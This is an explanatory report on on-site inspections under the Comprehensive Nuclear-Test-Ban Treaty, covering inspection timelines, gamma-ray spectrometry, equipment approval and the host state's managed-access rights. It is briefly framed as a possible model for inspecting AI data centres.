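# Restricted inspection equipment and managed access under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and their use as a model for inspecting AI facilities

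## What a test-ban inspection looks for and what the host state wants to protect

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or for any other purpose. It creates an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, which watches for violations and may send inspectors into a member state after a suspicious event. The inspectors would carry instruments that identify radioactive materials, and they might have to use them near test sites, weapons plants or fuel factories. The treaty therefore lets the host state, the one under inspection, limit what the instruments reveal. This arrangement is a possible model for AI agreements, because inspectors of an AI data centre would have to look for evidence of a broken rule on machines that also hold commercial and military secrets.

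### The treaty and its status

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) commits each member never to set off a nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for any other reason, and to stop anyone else from doing so in places it controls. The UN General Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3 (Aust, Asada and colleagues, *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2008). But the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, which have nuclear power or research reactors, ratify it.

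The treaty cannot enter into force without ratification by nine more states, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, and 188 have signed, according to the CTBTO release reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 24 September 2026, gives the same totals.

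The CTBTO cannot inspect any state until the treaty enters into force. For now, it can run its monitoring stations, train inspectors and hold exercises. Meanwhile, the informal halt to testing has come under strain. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests to start. His energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the United States had not tested eleven months later. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia had also threatened to resume testing.

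A dispute from February 2026 shows what the missing inspections would be for. US officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and one put the event at about magnitude 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denies testing. The CTBTO's stations recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said in a CTBTO statement (2026) that these data alone could not establish the cause. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. According to an earlier CTBTO statement (2026), 500 tonnes is about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Ben Dando, head of seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told NPR (2026) that the ratios of the seismic waves fitted an explosion. But the signal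 was weak, only one station had recorded it, and he thought a natural event was still possible.

Fresh radioactive debris at the spot could have settled the matter, if anyone had been allowed to go and look for it.

### From a suspicious event to a report

Any member state may request an on-site inspection, based on the CTBTO's monitoring data, its own sources such as satellites and national seismic stations, or both. The Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff (the Technical Secretariat), asks the accused state for an explanation and passes the answer to the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. Approval requires at least 30 votes. The accuser and the accused may speak in the debate but not vote. If the Council approves, the host has to let the inspectors in. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* describes the procedure as a challenge inspection, although the treaty does not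 use that label.

The treaty sets tight limits on nearly every step.

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| Accused state answers the request for clarification | 72 hours after receiving it |
| Executive Council votes | 96 hours after receiving the inspection request |
| Inspection team reaches the point of entry | 6 days after the Council receives the request |
| Team starts work in the inspection area | 72 hours after arrival |
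| Team sends a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| Inspection ends, without an extension | 60 days after approval |
| Inspection ends, with the longest extension | 130 days after approval |

Inspectors need to work quickly because the evidence fades. Aftershocks from an underground explosion grow rarer by the day, and many of the radionuclides (radioactive isotopes) that can reveal one have short half-lives. Barium-140, a common product of nuclear fission, has a half-life of just under 13 days, so about a quarter of it remains after 25 days and less than a thousandth after 130. Extending an inspection is therefore more useful for drilling and geophysical surveys than for finding barium.

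The inspection area must be in one piece, cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The US government's paragraph-by-paragraph analysis, which survives as the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, explains that the 50-kilometre rule prevents odd shapes, such as a strip one kilometre wide and a thousand long. The two events of June 2020 were about 59 kilometres apart by the CTBTO's published coordinates, so no single inspection area could have contained both points. Location estimates for such weak signals are uncertain, however, and the real distance may have been smaller.

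No more than 40 inspectors may be in the country at once, except during drilling, and none may be a citizen of the host state or of the state that requested the inspection. Their mandate, issued by the Director-General, specifies the inspection area, the planned activities, the team members and the equipment they may use. In the first 25 days they can look around, take photographs, measure radiation, sample soil, water and air, and monitor for aftershocks. Methods such as ground-penetrating radar and active seismic surveys must wait until the Council has received the progress report. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members (26 votes) decides within 72 hours to stop it. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate majority vote.

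According to the abstract of *On Site Inspection Radionuclide Measurements*, the team would first narrow the area with visual, seismic and radiological searches, then use surveys, samples and a field laboratory to look for definitive facts. The Council, not the team, judges whether those facts amount to a violation. It also considers whether the requesting state has abused its right to request an inspection.

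### How a gamma-ray spectrum identifies an isotope

The radionuclides are such important evidence because neither an earthquake nor a chemical explosion makes fission products. A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. When one of these nuclei decays, it often releases leftover energy as gamma rays, which are like X-rays but usually more energetic. The structure of the nucleus determines the gamma rays' energies, so they are the same wherever the decay happens. Barium-140 has a prominent gamma ray at 537 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and caesium-137 has one at 662 keV.

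A detector turns each gamma ray it catches into an electrical pulse whose size depends on the energy the ray left behind. Electronics sort the pulses by size into thousands of narrow bins and count them. The result is a gamma-ray spectrum, a graph with energy along the bottom and counts up the side. Rays of the same energy that leave all of it in the detector form a peak. Rays that scatter out after leaving only part of their energy form a broad, sloping background under the peaks.

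The position of a peak names the isotope, and further peaks in the right proportions confirm it. The area of the peak above the background gives the amount:

A = N / (ε × p × t)

Here A is the activity in becquerels, or decays per second, N is the number of counts in the peak after subtracting the background, and t is the counting time in seconds. The detector's efficiency, ε, is the fraction of the sample's gamma rays of that energy that it records in full, and p is the fraction of decays that produce that gamma ray. About 24 per cent of barium-140 decays produce the 537 keV ray. If a detector with an efficiency of 1 per cent collects 880 counts in that peak over an hour, the sample holds 880 / (0.01 × 0.24 × 3,600), or roughly 100 becquerels of barium-140.

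How well this works depends on how narrow the peaks are. In a high-purity germanium (HPGe) detector, the gamma ray frees electric charge directly inside a semiconductor, and the peak at 662 keV is little more than 1 keV wide. In a sodium iodide detector, the crystal gives off a flash of light that a sensor converts to a pulse. This process loses much of the precision, so the same peak is about 45 keV wide. But sodium iodide is cheaper, comes in large crystals that catch more rays, and works at ordinary temperatures, while germanium has to stay at around −180 °C. Sodium iodide is often the better tool for finding a hot spot quickly.

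A sodium iodide detector can find a hot spot, but it is much worse at identifying the isotopes in it. For example, the fission product zirconium-95 has strong gamma rays at 724 and 757 keV, and it decays into niobium-95, which has one at 766 keV. A germanium detector shows three separate peaks, while a sodium iodide detector shows one hump. It helps inspectors to distinguish the two isotopes because niobium builds up as zirconium decays, so their proportion helps to date the event. Real debris contains many isotopes, and the ground adds natural radioactivity, so the humps overlap.

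Inspectors would use both sorts of measurement. A CTBTO poster, *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality*, describes training in low-resolution and high-resolution surveys. The CTBTO says portable instruments can sometimes identify relevant isotopes on the spot, though it prefers to analyse samples in a field laboratory. *Evaluation of gamma-spectrometry equipment for on-site inspection* (Burnett, Mueller and Milbrath, 2017) assessed medium-resolution cadmium zinc telluride detectors alongside high-resolution germanium detectors for identifying 17 particulate radionuclides that indicate a nuclear explosion.

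### What else the spectrum shows

A germanium detector poses a problem for the host state because it records every gamma ray in its energy range at once, and an inspector cannot make it detect only fission products. Even a spectrum of ordinary soil shows potassium, thorium and uranium, and one taken near a weapons plant or a fuel factory may show much more.

Uranium-235, the isotope that makes bombs and most reactors work, emits a strong gamma ray at 186 keV. Uranium-238 can be detected through a decay product that emits one at 1,001 keV. With enough material in the detector's view, an analyst can compare the two and work out how enriched the uranium is. The peaks of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 likewise show whether plutonium is of the grade that weapon designers prefer. Americium-241 builds up in plutonium as it ages, so an analyst can use it to estimate when a plant last purified the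 plutonium. Safeguards inspectors, who check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, measure these things deliberately. A test-ban inspector doesn't need to know the enrichment of uranium stored nearby to determine whether a nuclear explosion recently took place.

A spectrum is also saved as a file, so a national laboratory could reanalyze it years later with better software and different questions. If the inspectors keep the whole spectrum, the host has to trust everyone who might ever hold a copy.

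The treaty gives the host some reason to worry about who will see what the inspectors find. The requesting state proposes the boundaries of the search area and, with the host's agreement, may send an observer, whom the team must keep informed of its findings. Member states nominate many of the inspectors, who presumably return to their old employers afterwards. The host has 48 hours to comment on the draft inspection report and to mark information that it considers irrelevant and wants kept inside the Technical Secretariat. The Director-General must accept the host's changes "wherever possible", but the host has no veto. The Director-General then sends the report to every member state. Even a government that has complied with the treaty may dislike these terms if it suspects that a rival has used a small earthquake as a pretext to look at its weapons complex.

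The CTBTO's treaty text also requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that will do the job, seek only the information they need, and keep what they learn confidential. A host that does not trust inspectors to follow these rules will also want instruments that are built to limit what they reveal.

The inspectors have a strong case for seeing everything, because they may have to persuade a divided Council that a nuclear-armed state has broken the treaty, and that state will attack any weakness in the evidence. A full spectrum lets analysts check that the detector was correctly calibrated, see whether a harmless isotope's peak overlaps an important one, and look for the other peaks the important isotope should produce. If they receive only a list of isotopes, they have to trust the filter that produced it. This can also hurt an innocent host, since a finding that no test took place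 will clear it only if other states believe the equipment would have detected one.

The same government can take both the inspector's side and the host's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that adversaries would cheat without detection, which is an inspector's complaint. In its analysis of the protocol, the United States takes the host's side. It says it will decide case by case how best to protect its national security through managed access, the treaty's rules for limiting what inspectors see and measure.

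As a compromise, the treaty lets the host state restrict radiation measurements so that inspectors learn only whether the relevant types and energies of radiation are present. *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections* traces the technical idea to papers, one of them American, that called for limits on what inspectors could extract from high-resolution spectra. It prefers the term "measurement restriction" to the earlier "blinding", which is fairer, since inspectors are still supposed to see the fission products. Warren and Milbrath (2017), in *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Measurement*, argue that restrictions must prove reliable across the wide range of situations an inspection could meet. To make it possible to test this, two US national laboratories compiled a set of spectra, some real and many simulated,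 from scenarios that complied with the treaty and scenarios that broke it.

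## Who decides what equipment inspectors may bring

The host's protection begins with the rules on which instruments inspectors may bring into the country. The member states adopt the equipment list together, in advance. When an inspection comes, the host cannot veto equipment on the list and may only check the shipment against it.

### What makes equipment "approved"

Under the treaty's Protocol, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat, is to consider and approve a list of inspection equipment at its first session. Any member may propose items. The Conference tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A state that doesn't want germanium detectors in its weapons plants can therefore object long before anyone accuses it of a violation, but it cannot block them on its own.

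The list covers core equipment, which is used for the inspection techniques that the Protocol permits, and auxiliary equipment, which is anything else the team needs to work effectively and on time. For example, a radiation detector is core equipment, while the generator that powers it is presumably auxiliary.

Equipment is fully approved only when the Conference has listed its type and the Technical Secretariat has certified the particular item. For each inspection, the Secretariat must certify the calibration, maintenance and protection of the equipment it sends. It also attaches seals and supplies documents so that the host can tell that the certification is genuine. The Secretariat keeps and maintains the permanent stock. It may also obtain listed equipment from member states, which then maintain and calibrate it themselves, but the treaty text does not exempt these items from certification.

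Approval alone does not get an item into the country. It must also be on the equipment list in the inspection mandate.

### The check at the point of entry

The host checks the equipment where the team enters the country, with inspectors present. It may exclude an item that does not conform to the mandate or that has not been approved and certified. Otherwise, the host may not stop the team from bringing the equipment in or using it in accordance with the treaty. According to the US government's analysis, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, an item that is on the mandate's list and has been approved "may not be excluded".

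The check has to be quick because the host must get the team and its approved equipment to the inspection area within 36 hours of their arrival, unless the two sides agree on another time. The journey alone may take up to 24 hours, since each state only has to choose entry points from which a team could reach any inspection area within a day. That could leave only 12 hours for the check and everything else.

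Inspectors may bring a large amount of equipment to check. The CTBTO expected to move about 150 tonnes of it for its 2026 field exercise in Namibia, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Some was to go by sea, which would probably be too slow for a real inspection team, since it would have only six days to arrive.

The CTBTO has built a database to track its equipment. Its *Annual Report 2019* (2022) describes a system for managing maintenance, calibration and certification, with radio tags to follow the containers. According to its annual report for 2020 (CTBTO, 2022), a modified version was available for checks at the point of entry, and the organisation had by then configured just over half of its deployable equipment in the system.

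An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the case since the Secretariat closed it, and a calibration record is evidence that the detector reads energies correctly. Neither shows the host what data the software stores. The Protocol gives the host a right to check that the equipment has been approved and certified, but it does not mention a right to open the case or read the code.

A host that wants to know more about the equipment has to learn it beforehand. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under a different treaty, has a procedure for this. Its member states asked its Director-General to help national authorities familiarise themselves with approved equipment, according to the OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025). The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) does something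 similar on a small scale. Its annual report for 2025 describes eight sessions at its centre in Seibersdorf, Austria, where 45 experts from 21 states got hands-on experience of the inspection equipment, which is as useful to future hosts as to future inspectors (CTBTO, 2026).

Equipment that passes the check is inviolable, subject to the treaty's other provisions, and exempt from customs duties. The observer from the requesting state has most of the inspectors' privileges, but not this protection for equipment. According to the US analysis, the exception prevents observers from using their immunity to bring in unauthorised equipment or take samples out.

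Communications equipment is an exception to the rule against a host veto. Inspectors have the right to talk to each other and to the Secretariat at all times. But they may use their own radios or satellite phones, even approved and certified ones, only with the host's consent and only to the extent that the host does not provide other telecommunications. The team may therefore have to report to the Secretariat in Vienna over the host's network, though it has the right to send those messages in code.

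### When inspectors may use each technique

The Protocol lists eight groups of techniques, and inspectors may use no others. The team can use five of them from the start, but equipment for the other three may go unused for weeks, even after it has been approved.

| Techniques | What inspectors look for | When they may start |
|---|---|---|
| Position finding | Boundaries and coordinates | At once |
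| Visual observation, photography, video, multispectral and infrared imaging | Anomalies and artefacts | At once |
| Gamma radiation measurements | Unusual radiation and its source | At once |
| Sampling of solids, liquids and gases | Traces of an explosion | At once |
| Passive seismic monitoring | Aftershocks | At once |
| Resonance seismometry and active seismic surveys | Underground cavities and rubble | After approved continuation |
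| Magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar, electrical conductivity | Buried objects and other anomalies | After approved continuation |
| Drilling | Radioactive samples from below ground | After separate approval by the Executive Council |

The order roughly follows the course of the search. The US analysis explains that the later techniques generally suit an area the team has already narrowed down, and that many of them need heavier equipment. The later techniques may also be harder for a host to accept, because a radar survey, for example, can show a tunnel whatever its purpose. But the Council could approve drilling early, within the first 25 days, if the team already knew where to drill.

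The mandate can change during an inspection. When a Council decision makes it necessary, the Director-General may update the planned activities, the team's membership and the equipment list, and must notify the host immediately. A host might therefore be entitled to refuse a magnetometer on the first day but have to admit it a month later. If the team asks for more than the standard 60 days, it must say which techniques it intends to use in the extra time.

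The CTBTO may be permitted to use a technique that it is not yet able to carry out. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists gaps in its capabilities that include active seismic surveys, drilling and the measurement of argon-37, a radioactive gas that neutrons from an underground explosion produce in the surrounding rock. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had most of the key components for its prototype argon-37 system but was still designing it. It had made more progress on seismic surveys, with a field test in a Slovak cave area that used an optical fibre as a long row of vibration sensors. China provided much of the technical support.

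Inspectors must return any material that turns out to be irrelevant to the inspection, whatever technique they use. This rule works better for soil samples than for data files, which inspectors could copy before returning them.

### What may go on the aircraft

Inspection flights have their own, shorter equipment list. The team has a right to one overflight of the inspection area, lasting no more than 12 hours in total. On that flight, inspectors may use field glasses, passive location-finding equipment, video cameras and hand-held still cameras. They may use portable equipment for multispectral imaging, gamma spectroscopy and magnetic mapping only on additional flights, which need the host's agreement. According to the US analysis, magnetic mapping must also wait until the inspection has continued past its first stage.

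Inspectors can use the gamma spectrometer on the ground from the first day, within the limits of managed access, but they can use it from a helicopter only if the host agrees. A refusal could slow the search considerably, since 40 people would have to survey up to 1,000 square kilometres by car and on foot. The Conference could not remove this restriction by adding an airborne spectrometer to the equipment list, because the restriction is in the Protocol itself.

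The host may also supply its own aircraft and crew, with equipment already installed to the standards of the Operational Manual, the detailed rulebook for inspections. If the Secretariat provides the aircraft, the host may check that the equipment on board is approved. Up to four inspectors and up to two host representatives may be on the flight, and the aircraft may fly no higher than 1,500 metres above the surface.

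In 2025 the CTBTO upgraded its equipment for the first overflight. Four inspectors can now record at the same time, and the system links each entry to a location and stores it centrally. The equipment consists only of cameras and position finders, so it appears to fit the Protocol's list, although the 1996 term "hand-held still cameras" was probably written with film cameras in mind.

### A list still in draft

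The main equipment list has taken so long partly because technology has kept changing. Work on it began at the first inspection workshop in 1997, according to *Development of the first comprehensive draft list of equipment* (Malich, Blanchard and colleagues, 2021). By March 2000 the Secretariat had a 17-page paper of specifications for cameras, visual observation and position finding, catalogued as the UN's *On-site inspection equipment* (2000). By 2007, attention had shifted to digital cameras.

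*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes a five-day meeting in Baden, Austria, in May 2011, where experts met to rework the part of the list that covers techniques available from the start of an inspection. They used the format of the OPCW's equipment list, as a previous workshop had recommended. For each item, the table had room for a description, general and specific operational requirements, technical specifications, and requirements for certification and calibration. Six groups of experts each had a day and a half to fill in as much as they could.

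The camera group decided that commercial digital cameras were good enough. It left out cameras specially built into aircraft, as well as instant cameras, because the screen on a digital camera could serve the same purpose as an instant print. This was a sensible simplification, but digital images are harder for the host to control. Both sides can look at a print and lock it away, whereas a digital camera stores a file that anyone can copy perfectly, and many models also have a radio. A useful specification therefore has to cover storage and transmission as well as picture quality.

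The entries for photography, visual observation, position finding and aftershock monitoring were fairly complete, but those for multispectral imaging, radionuclide sampling and radiation surveys still needed considerable development. The unfinished entries therefore included those for radiation equipment, which could reveal the most about a weapons plant.

Sweeney attributes the unevenness to the state of the technologies, the participants' expertise and the lack of an agreed concept of operations, which would set out what the equipment has to do and how the team will use it. The lack of a concept of operations matters because the sensitivity a detector needs depends on how close it will get to a sample and how long it will count. One participant, Mohammad Zahmatkesh, also raised software checks and measurement restrictions.

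Gilbert Sateia, one of the workshop's chairs, described the drafting as a cycle in which the organisation would buy equipment based on an initial list, use it for tests and training, and then revise the specifications. This process took most of another decade. In 2019 the Secretariat submitted revised specifications for position finding, visual observation and multispectral imaging. At the end of 2020 it drafted the first comprehensive list, which covered every permitted technique except drilling. National experts were to discuss the list before it went to Working Group B, the signatories' technical committee. In mid-2021 the signatories were still reviewing it, according to Malich and colleagues.

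The equipment list remains a draft because only the Conference can approve it, and the Conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force. The same is true of the Operational Manual, which will contain the specifications for using the equipment and must take account of confidentiality. According to the CTBTO's account of its inspection work in 2025, states were still working on the manual. The account does not mention the equipment list.

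No equipment has been formally approved, so the detectors in Seibersdorf are only candidates. If the treaty entered into force and the first Conference failed to agree on a list, a host could lawfully exclude every instrument the team brought. This is a strong reason to finish the draft early. But an early list can go out of date, as the one with film cameras did, and the paragraph that creates the list sets no timetable for revising it. General specifications would stay current longer, but the host would know less about what equipment the team will bring.

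### Three disputed detectors

Suppose the Conference has adopted the list and a team arrives with a germanium detector of a listed type. The mandate names the detector, but the Secretariat's certification is missing, so the host may exclude it. The team can use a certified spare if it has one, or wait for a replacement. It can also ask to borrow a detector from the host, which must comply "to the extent it can", but inspectors would then be relying on an instrument that the accused state has looked after.

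The host could also choose to admit the uncertified detector, since the Protocol permits but does not require its exclusion. Even then, inspectors might do better not to use it, because if it found fission products, the host would first argue that the detector was uncertified.

Now suppose the detector has its certification and seals, but someone in Vienna left it off the mandate's equipment list. The host may exclude it again, and this time a spare of the same type won't help. Under the Protocol, the Director-General updates the list when a Council decision makes it necessary, and the next scheduled decision comes after the 25-day progress report. By then, most of any barium-140 would have decayed. Whoever drafts a mandate therefore has good reason to list everything the team could conceivably need, although the duty to inspect in the least intrusive way is a reason to list less.

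The last detector is certified and listed in the mandate, but the host does not want it on site, perhaps because its resolution is good enough to reveal the enrichment of uranium in a nearby store. The host still has to let it in. At the briefing on arrival, the host can explain its worries and suggest changes to the inspection plan. The team must take these suggestions into account but need not accept them.

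Under the managed access rules, the host can still restrict what an approved detector measures at a sensitive place, but it must then make every reasonable effort to give the inspectors what they need by other means. It has no such obligation when it turns away an uncertified detector at the airport.

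## Managed access: what the host may close and what it still owes

Once the inspectors reach the inspection area, the host can limit where a detector goes and what it measures, but can no longer object to the detector's paperwork. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013), a guide from the CTBTO's legal staff, defines managed access as the arrangements a host makes to protect sensitive places and unrelated secrets. The host still gives inspectors limited access or, if it shuts them out completely, offers another way to show that it has complied.

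In the treaty, "access" covers both the entry of people and equipment and the work they do inside the area. A host that lets inspectors walk up to a fuel store but restricts their use of a spectrometer has therefore restricted access, and it owes them an alternative, as it would if it had refused them entry.

### Rights and matching duties

The main rules on managed access are in paragraphs 86 to 96 of the Protocol, which build on Article IV of the treaty. Under the treaty, most of the host's rights come with a duty, a condition or something the inspectors may still do.

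| The host may | What limits this right |
|---|---|
| Protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential information anywhere in the inspection area | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the mandate by other means |
| Shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment | It may not use this to conceal a violation |
| Restrict radiation measurements | Inspectors still learn whether relevant types and energies of radiation are present |
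| Restrict sampling and analysis | Inspectors still learn whether relevant products are present |
| Keep buildings closed until the inspection continues past its first stage | Inspectors may pass through a building to reach a mine or large cavern they cannot enter another way |
| Restrict later entry to buildings, or prohibit it in exceptional cases | A prohibition needs a reasonable justification |
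| Declare restricted-access sites | Inspectors may work up to the boundary, look at open ground inside, and enter if they show it is necessary |
| Make the final decision on any access | It must take its treaty obligations into account |

The last right is the strongest, because inspectors cannot overrule the host on site. According to the US government's analysis, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States may need to deny access to certain areas in exceptional cases, but a host that does so must still take other steps to demonstrate its compliance.

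The treaty does not list these other steps. A host might let inspectors collect soil just outside a fence, admit one inspector instead of five, or hand over records from its own seismic stations. Its duty is to make an effort, so a host acting in good faith could meet its obligation even if no alternative answers the inspectors' question. The two sides may then argue about one building for weeks, but under the Protocol their argument must not delay the rest of the inspection.

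Article IV lets the host take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures, so a government might need a warrant before letting foreign inspectors into a private factory. This provision does not excuse a state that never passed the necessary laws. Tabassi and colleagues cite the general rule that a state cannot use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and they note that national inspection laws commonly include a duty to ensure access.

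The host may shroud objects and restrict measurements throughout the inspection area, however large it is. Only the restricted-access sites have a size limit.

### How much land the host can close

Each restricted-access site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all the sites together may cover at most 50, which is 5 per cent of a full-size inspection area. There is no limit on the number of sites, so a host could draw twelve sites of 4 square kilometres and one of 2, or fifty sites of 1 square kilometre around individual plants.

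The host may close up to 50 square kilometres in total, whatever the size of the inspection area. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area of the CTBTO's exercise in Namibia as about 900 square kilometres. A host could close about 5.6 per cent of an area that size. If the requesting state asked for only 100 square kilometres, the host could close half.

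The limit on each site matters more than the total because it determines how close inspectors can get to whatever is inside. A square site of 4 square kilometres is 2 kilometres on each side, so its centre lies 1 kilometre from the nearest edge. Three-quarters of the ground is within 500 metres of an edge. A host can gain a little distance by making the site round, but no shape does better than a circle. In a site of area A, the greatest possible distance from any point to the boundary is

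d = √(A / π)

For 4 square kilometres, that comes to 1.13 kilometres.

A host might try to get around this limit by placing sites side by side. Twelve square sites in three columns of four, with no gaps, would form a block 6 kilometres wide and 8 kilometres long, with its centre 3 kilometres from the nearest open ground. The Protocol therefore requires sites to be at least 20 metres apart and to have accessible boundaries. The gaps barely enlarge the block, to 6.04 by 8.06 kilometres, but inspectors can travel along them, so no point is more than 1 kilometre from a place where they may put an instrument. Inspectors would still have a lot of boundary to cover, about 102 kilometres if thirteen square sites used up the whole allowance.

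Some instruments work much better than others from the boundary. A seismometer there has a good chance of recording small aftershocks under the centre, since a kilometre is a short distance for seismic waves, but a gamma-ray detector has almost no chance of picking up fallout on the ground at the centre. Air absorbs or scatters about half of caesium-137's 662 keV gamma rays every 75 metres, so only about one in ten thousand would cross a kilometre undisturbed, and those would be spread very thinly. The inspectors would have to rely on wind or water having carried some of the fallout to the boundary.

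Inspectors may also look at all open places inside the site from its boundary, which is much more useful in a desert than in a forest.

The host does not have to announce its restricted-access sites when the team arrives. It must give the team leader a site's size, location and boundaries only when the team seeks access to a place that contains all or part of it. The US analysis points out that a host may therefore never have to reveal some of its sites. This protects the host, because a complete map of the sites would show inspectors, and any observer from the accusing state, where it keeps its secrets. But the rule is also open to abuse, because the host can wait to see where the inspectors are heading before it decides what to close.

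### How inspectors can get in after all

Inspectors must first make every reasonable effort to do their work outside a restricted-access site. If that is not enough, they must credibly demonstrate to the host that they cannot carry out the necessary activities from outside and need to enter to fulfil their mandate. The host must then admit some of them for specific tasks. The team must keep the number who enter to the minimum, and the two sides negotiate the details. The host may cover sensitive equipment before they enter.

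Suppose seismometers along a boundary record a cluster of tiny tremors beneath a closed site. The team samples gas from the soil at the edge and finds nothing. This proves little, because radioactive gas from an underground explosion may come up through cracks directly above it, 700 metres from where the team sampled. The team leader now has a specific argument for going in, which would be much harder to turn down than a request to "have a look around". She could ask for two inspectors to take gas samples at four marked points for a day, and offer to leave their cameras behind. The host might reply that its own staff will drill the sampling holes while the inspectors watch. Either arrangement would give the team its samples without a tour of the plant.

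The rules for buildings are stricter. Inspectors may ask to enter a restricted-access site at any time, but they can't enter a building to inspect it until the inspection continues past its first stage, which can take 25 days or more. Until then they may only pass through a building to reach a mine, excavation or large cavern that has no other way in, along a route the host chooses. After the first stage, the team leader must name the building, the purpose of entry, the number of inspectors and the activities they plan. Even if the leader shows that entry is necessary, the host may prohibit it in exceptional cases with reasonable justification. The paragraph on restricted-access sites contains no such exception, although the host's general right to make the final decision applies to those sites too.

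The weakness of both procedures is that the inspectors must convince the host, which may have the most to lose from letting them in. The Protocol provides no neutral judge to rule on the spot and sets no deadline for the negotiations, so a host could keep asking for a better explanation while the radionuclides decay. The inspectors' main leverage is that their report will describe what happened.

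Managed access depends heavily on bargaining, so the CTBTO trains people for it. The CTBTO describes a course for team leaders that includes practice negotiations with people playing the host's representatives, such as one over where to put the base of operations. It also reports that in a 2023 tabletop exercise, Panama's ambassador played the host's ambassador and negotiated with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, over the confidentiality of inspection information.

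The Namibian exercise was a much larger rehearsal, involving about 250 experts from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It followed similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Floyd said in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) that one group played the inspection team, while others played the host and the states requesting the inspection. He found the realism useful because nobody can foresee everything when planning on paper.

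An exercise like this can show whether the procedures are workable and whether 40 people can complete them in time. It is weaker evidence of how a hostile government would use its final say on access, because the people playing the host had no real weapons plant to protect. Floyd said there was no nuclear material at the site.

### Photographs, flights and samples

The host also has rights over what inspectors record and take away. It may examine all their photographs, measurements and samples, and ask for copies of all photographs and measurements. It may keep any photograph, or part of one, that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection. It may also keep the originals and first copies of photographs, and provide its own camera operator to take the pictures the inspectors request.

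The host and the inspectors can also keep a disputed photograph under joint seal inside the country, for example when the host says it shows a secret radar and the inspectors think it shows drilling equipment. The host cannot then destroy or replace the photograph without breaking the seal, which the inspectors would notice.

Under the Protocol, the host may examine a gamma-ray spectrum and receive a copy, but the right to keep photographs does not extend to measurements such as spectra. A host worried about what a spectrum would reveal therefore has good reason to restrict the measurement beforehand instead of arguing about the file afterwards.

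Overflights have their own managed access rules. Over sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection, the host may limit the aircraft's altitude, the number of passes, how long it hovers, the type of aircraft, the number of inspectors on board and the kind of observations they make. The host may forbid a flight over such a site only in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification. If the inspectors think the limits may prevent them from fulfilling their mandate, the host must make every reasonable effort to offer another means of inspection.

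These sensitive sites do not have to be restricted-access sites, and the 50 square kilometre limit does not apply to them. A host could therefore keep aircraft high over a large military base without using up any of the land it may close to inspectors on the ground. According to the US analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators defined the right to overflights carefully because many states considered them sensitive.

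Samples can reveal even more than a spectrum, because a laboratory can analyse them for months with better instruments than inspectors can carry. Inspectors may collect and remove relevant samples, subject to managed access. They must analyse them on site whenever possible, and the host may watch the analysis. They may send a sample abroad only if they demonstrate that they cannot do the necessary analysis on site. At least two laboratories designated by the organisation must then analyse it, and the Director-General is responsible for protecting its confidentiality.

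The host may keep part of every sample and take a duplicate. As the US analysis notes, this gives it two ways to check the inspectors' results, so it can challenge a false finding with its own evidence. It may also ask for unused material back.

A host may be alarmed that the rule on two laboratories does not exclude laboratories in the host state or the requesting state, as long as the organisation has designated them. Soil from beside a weapons plant could therefore be analysed in the state that requested the inspection. The Director-General chooses among the designated laboratories and could avoid this, but the Protocol does not require it. A cautious host would do better to insist on analysis in the field laboratory, with host staff present.

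### How this compares with chemical weapons inspections

Managed access does not let the host refuse the whole inspection, which would violate the treaty, according to Tabassi and colleagues. But test-ban inspectors do not have "anytime, anywhere" access in the country either. They need the Council's approval, and even inside the area in their mandate they may have to wait weeks to enter a building.

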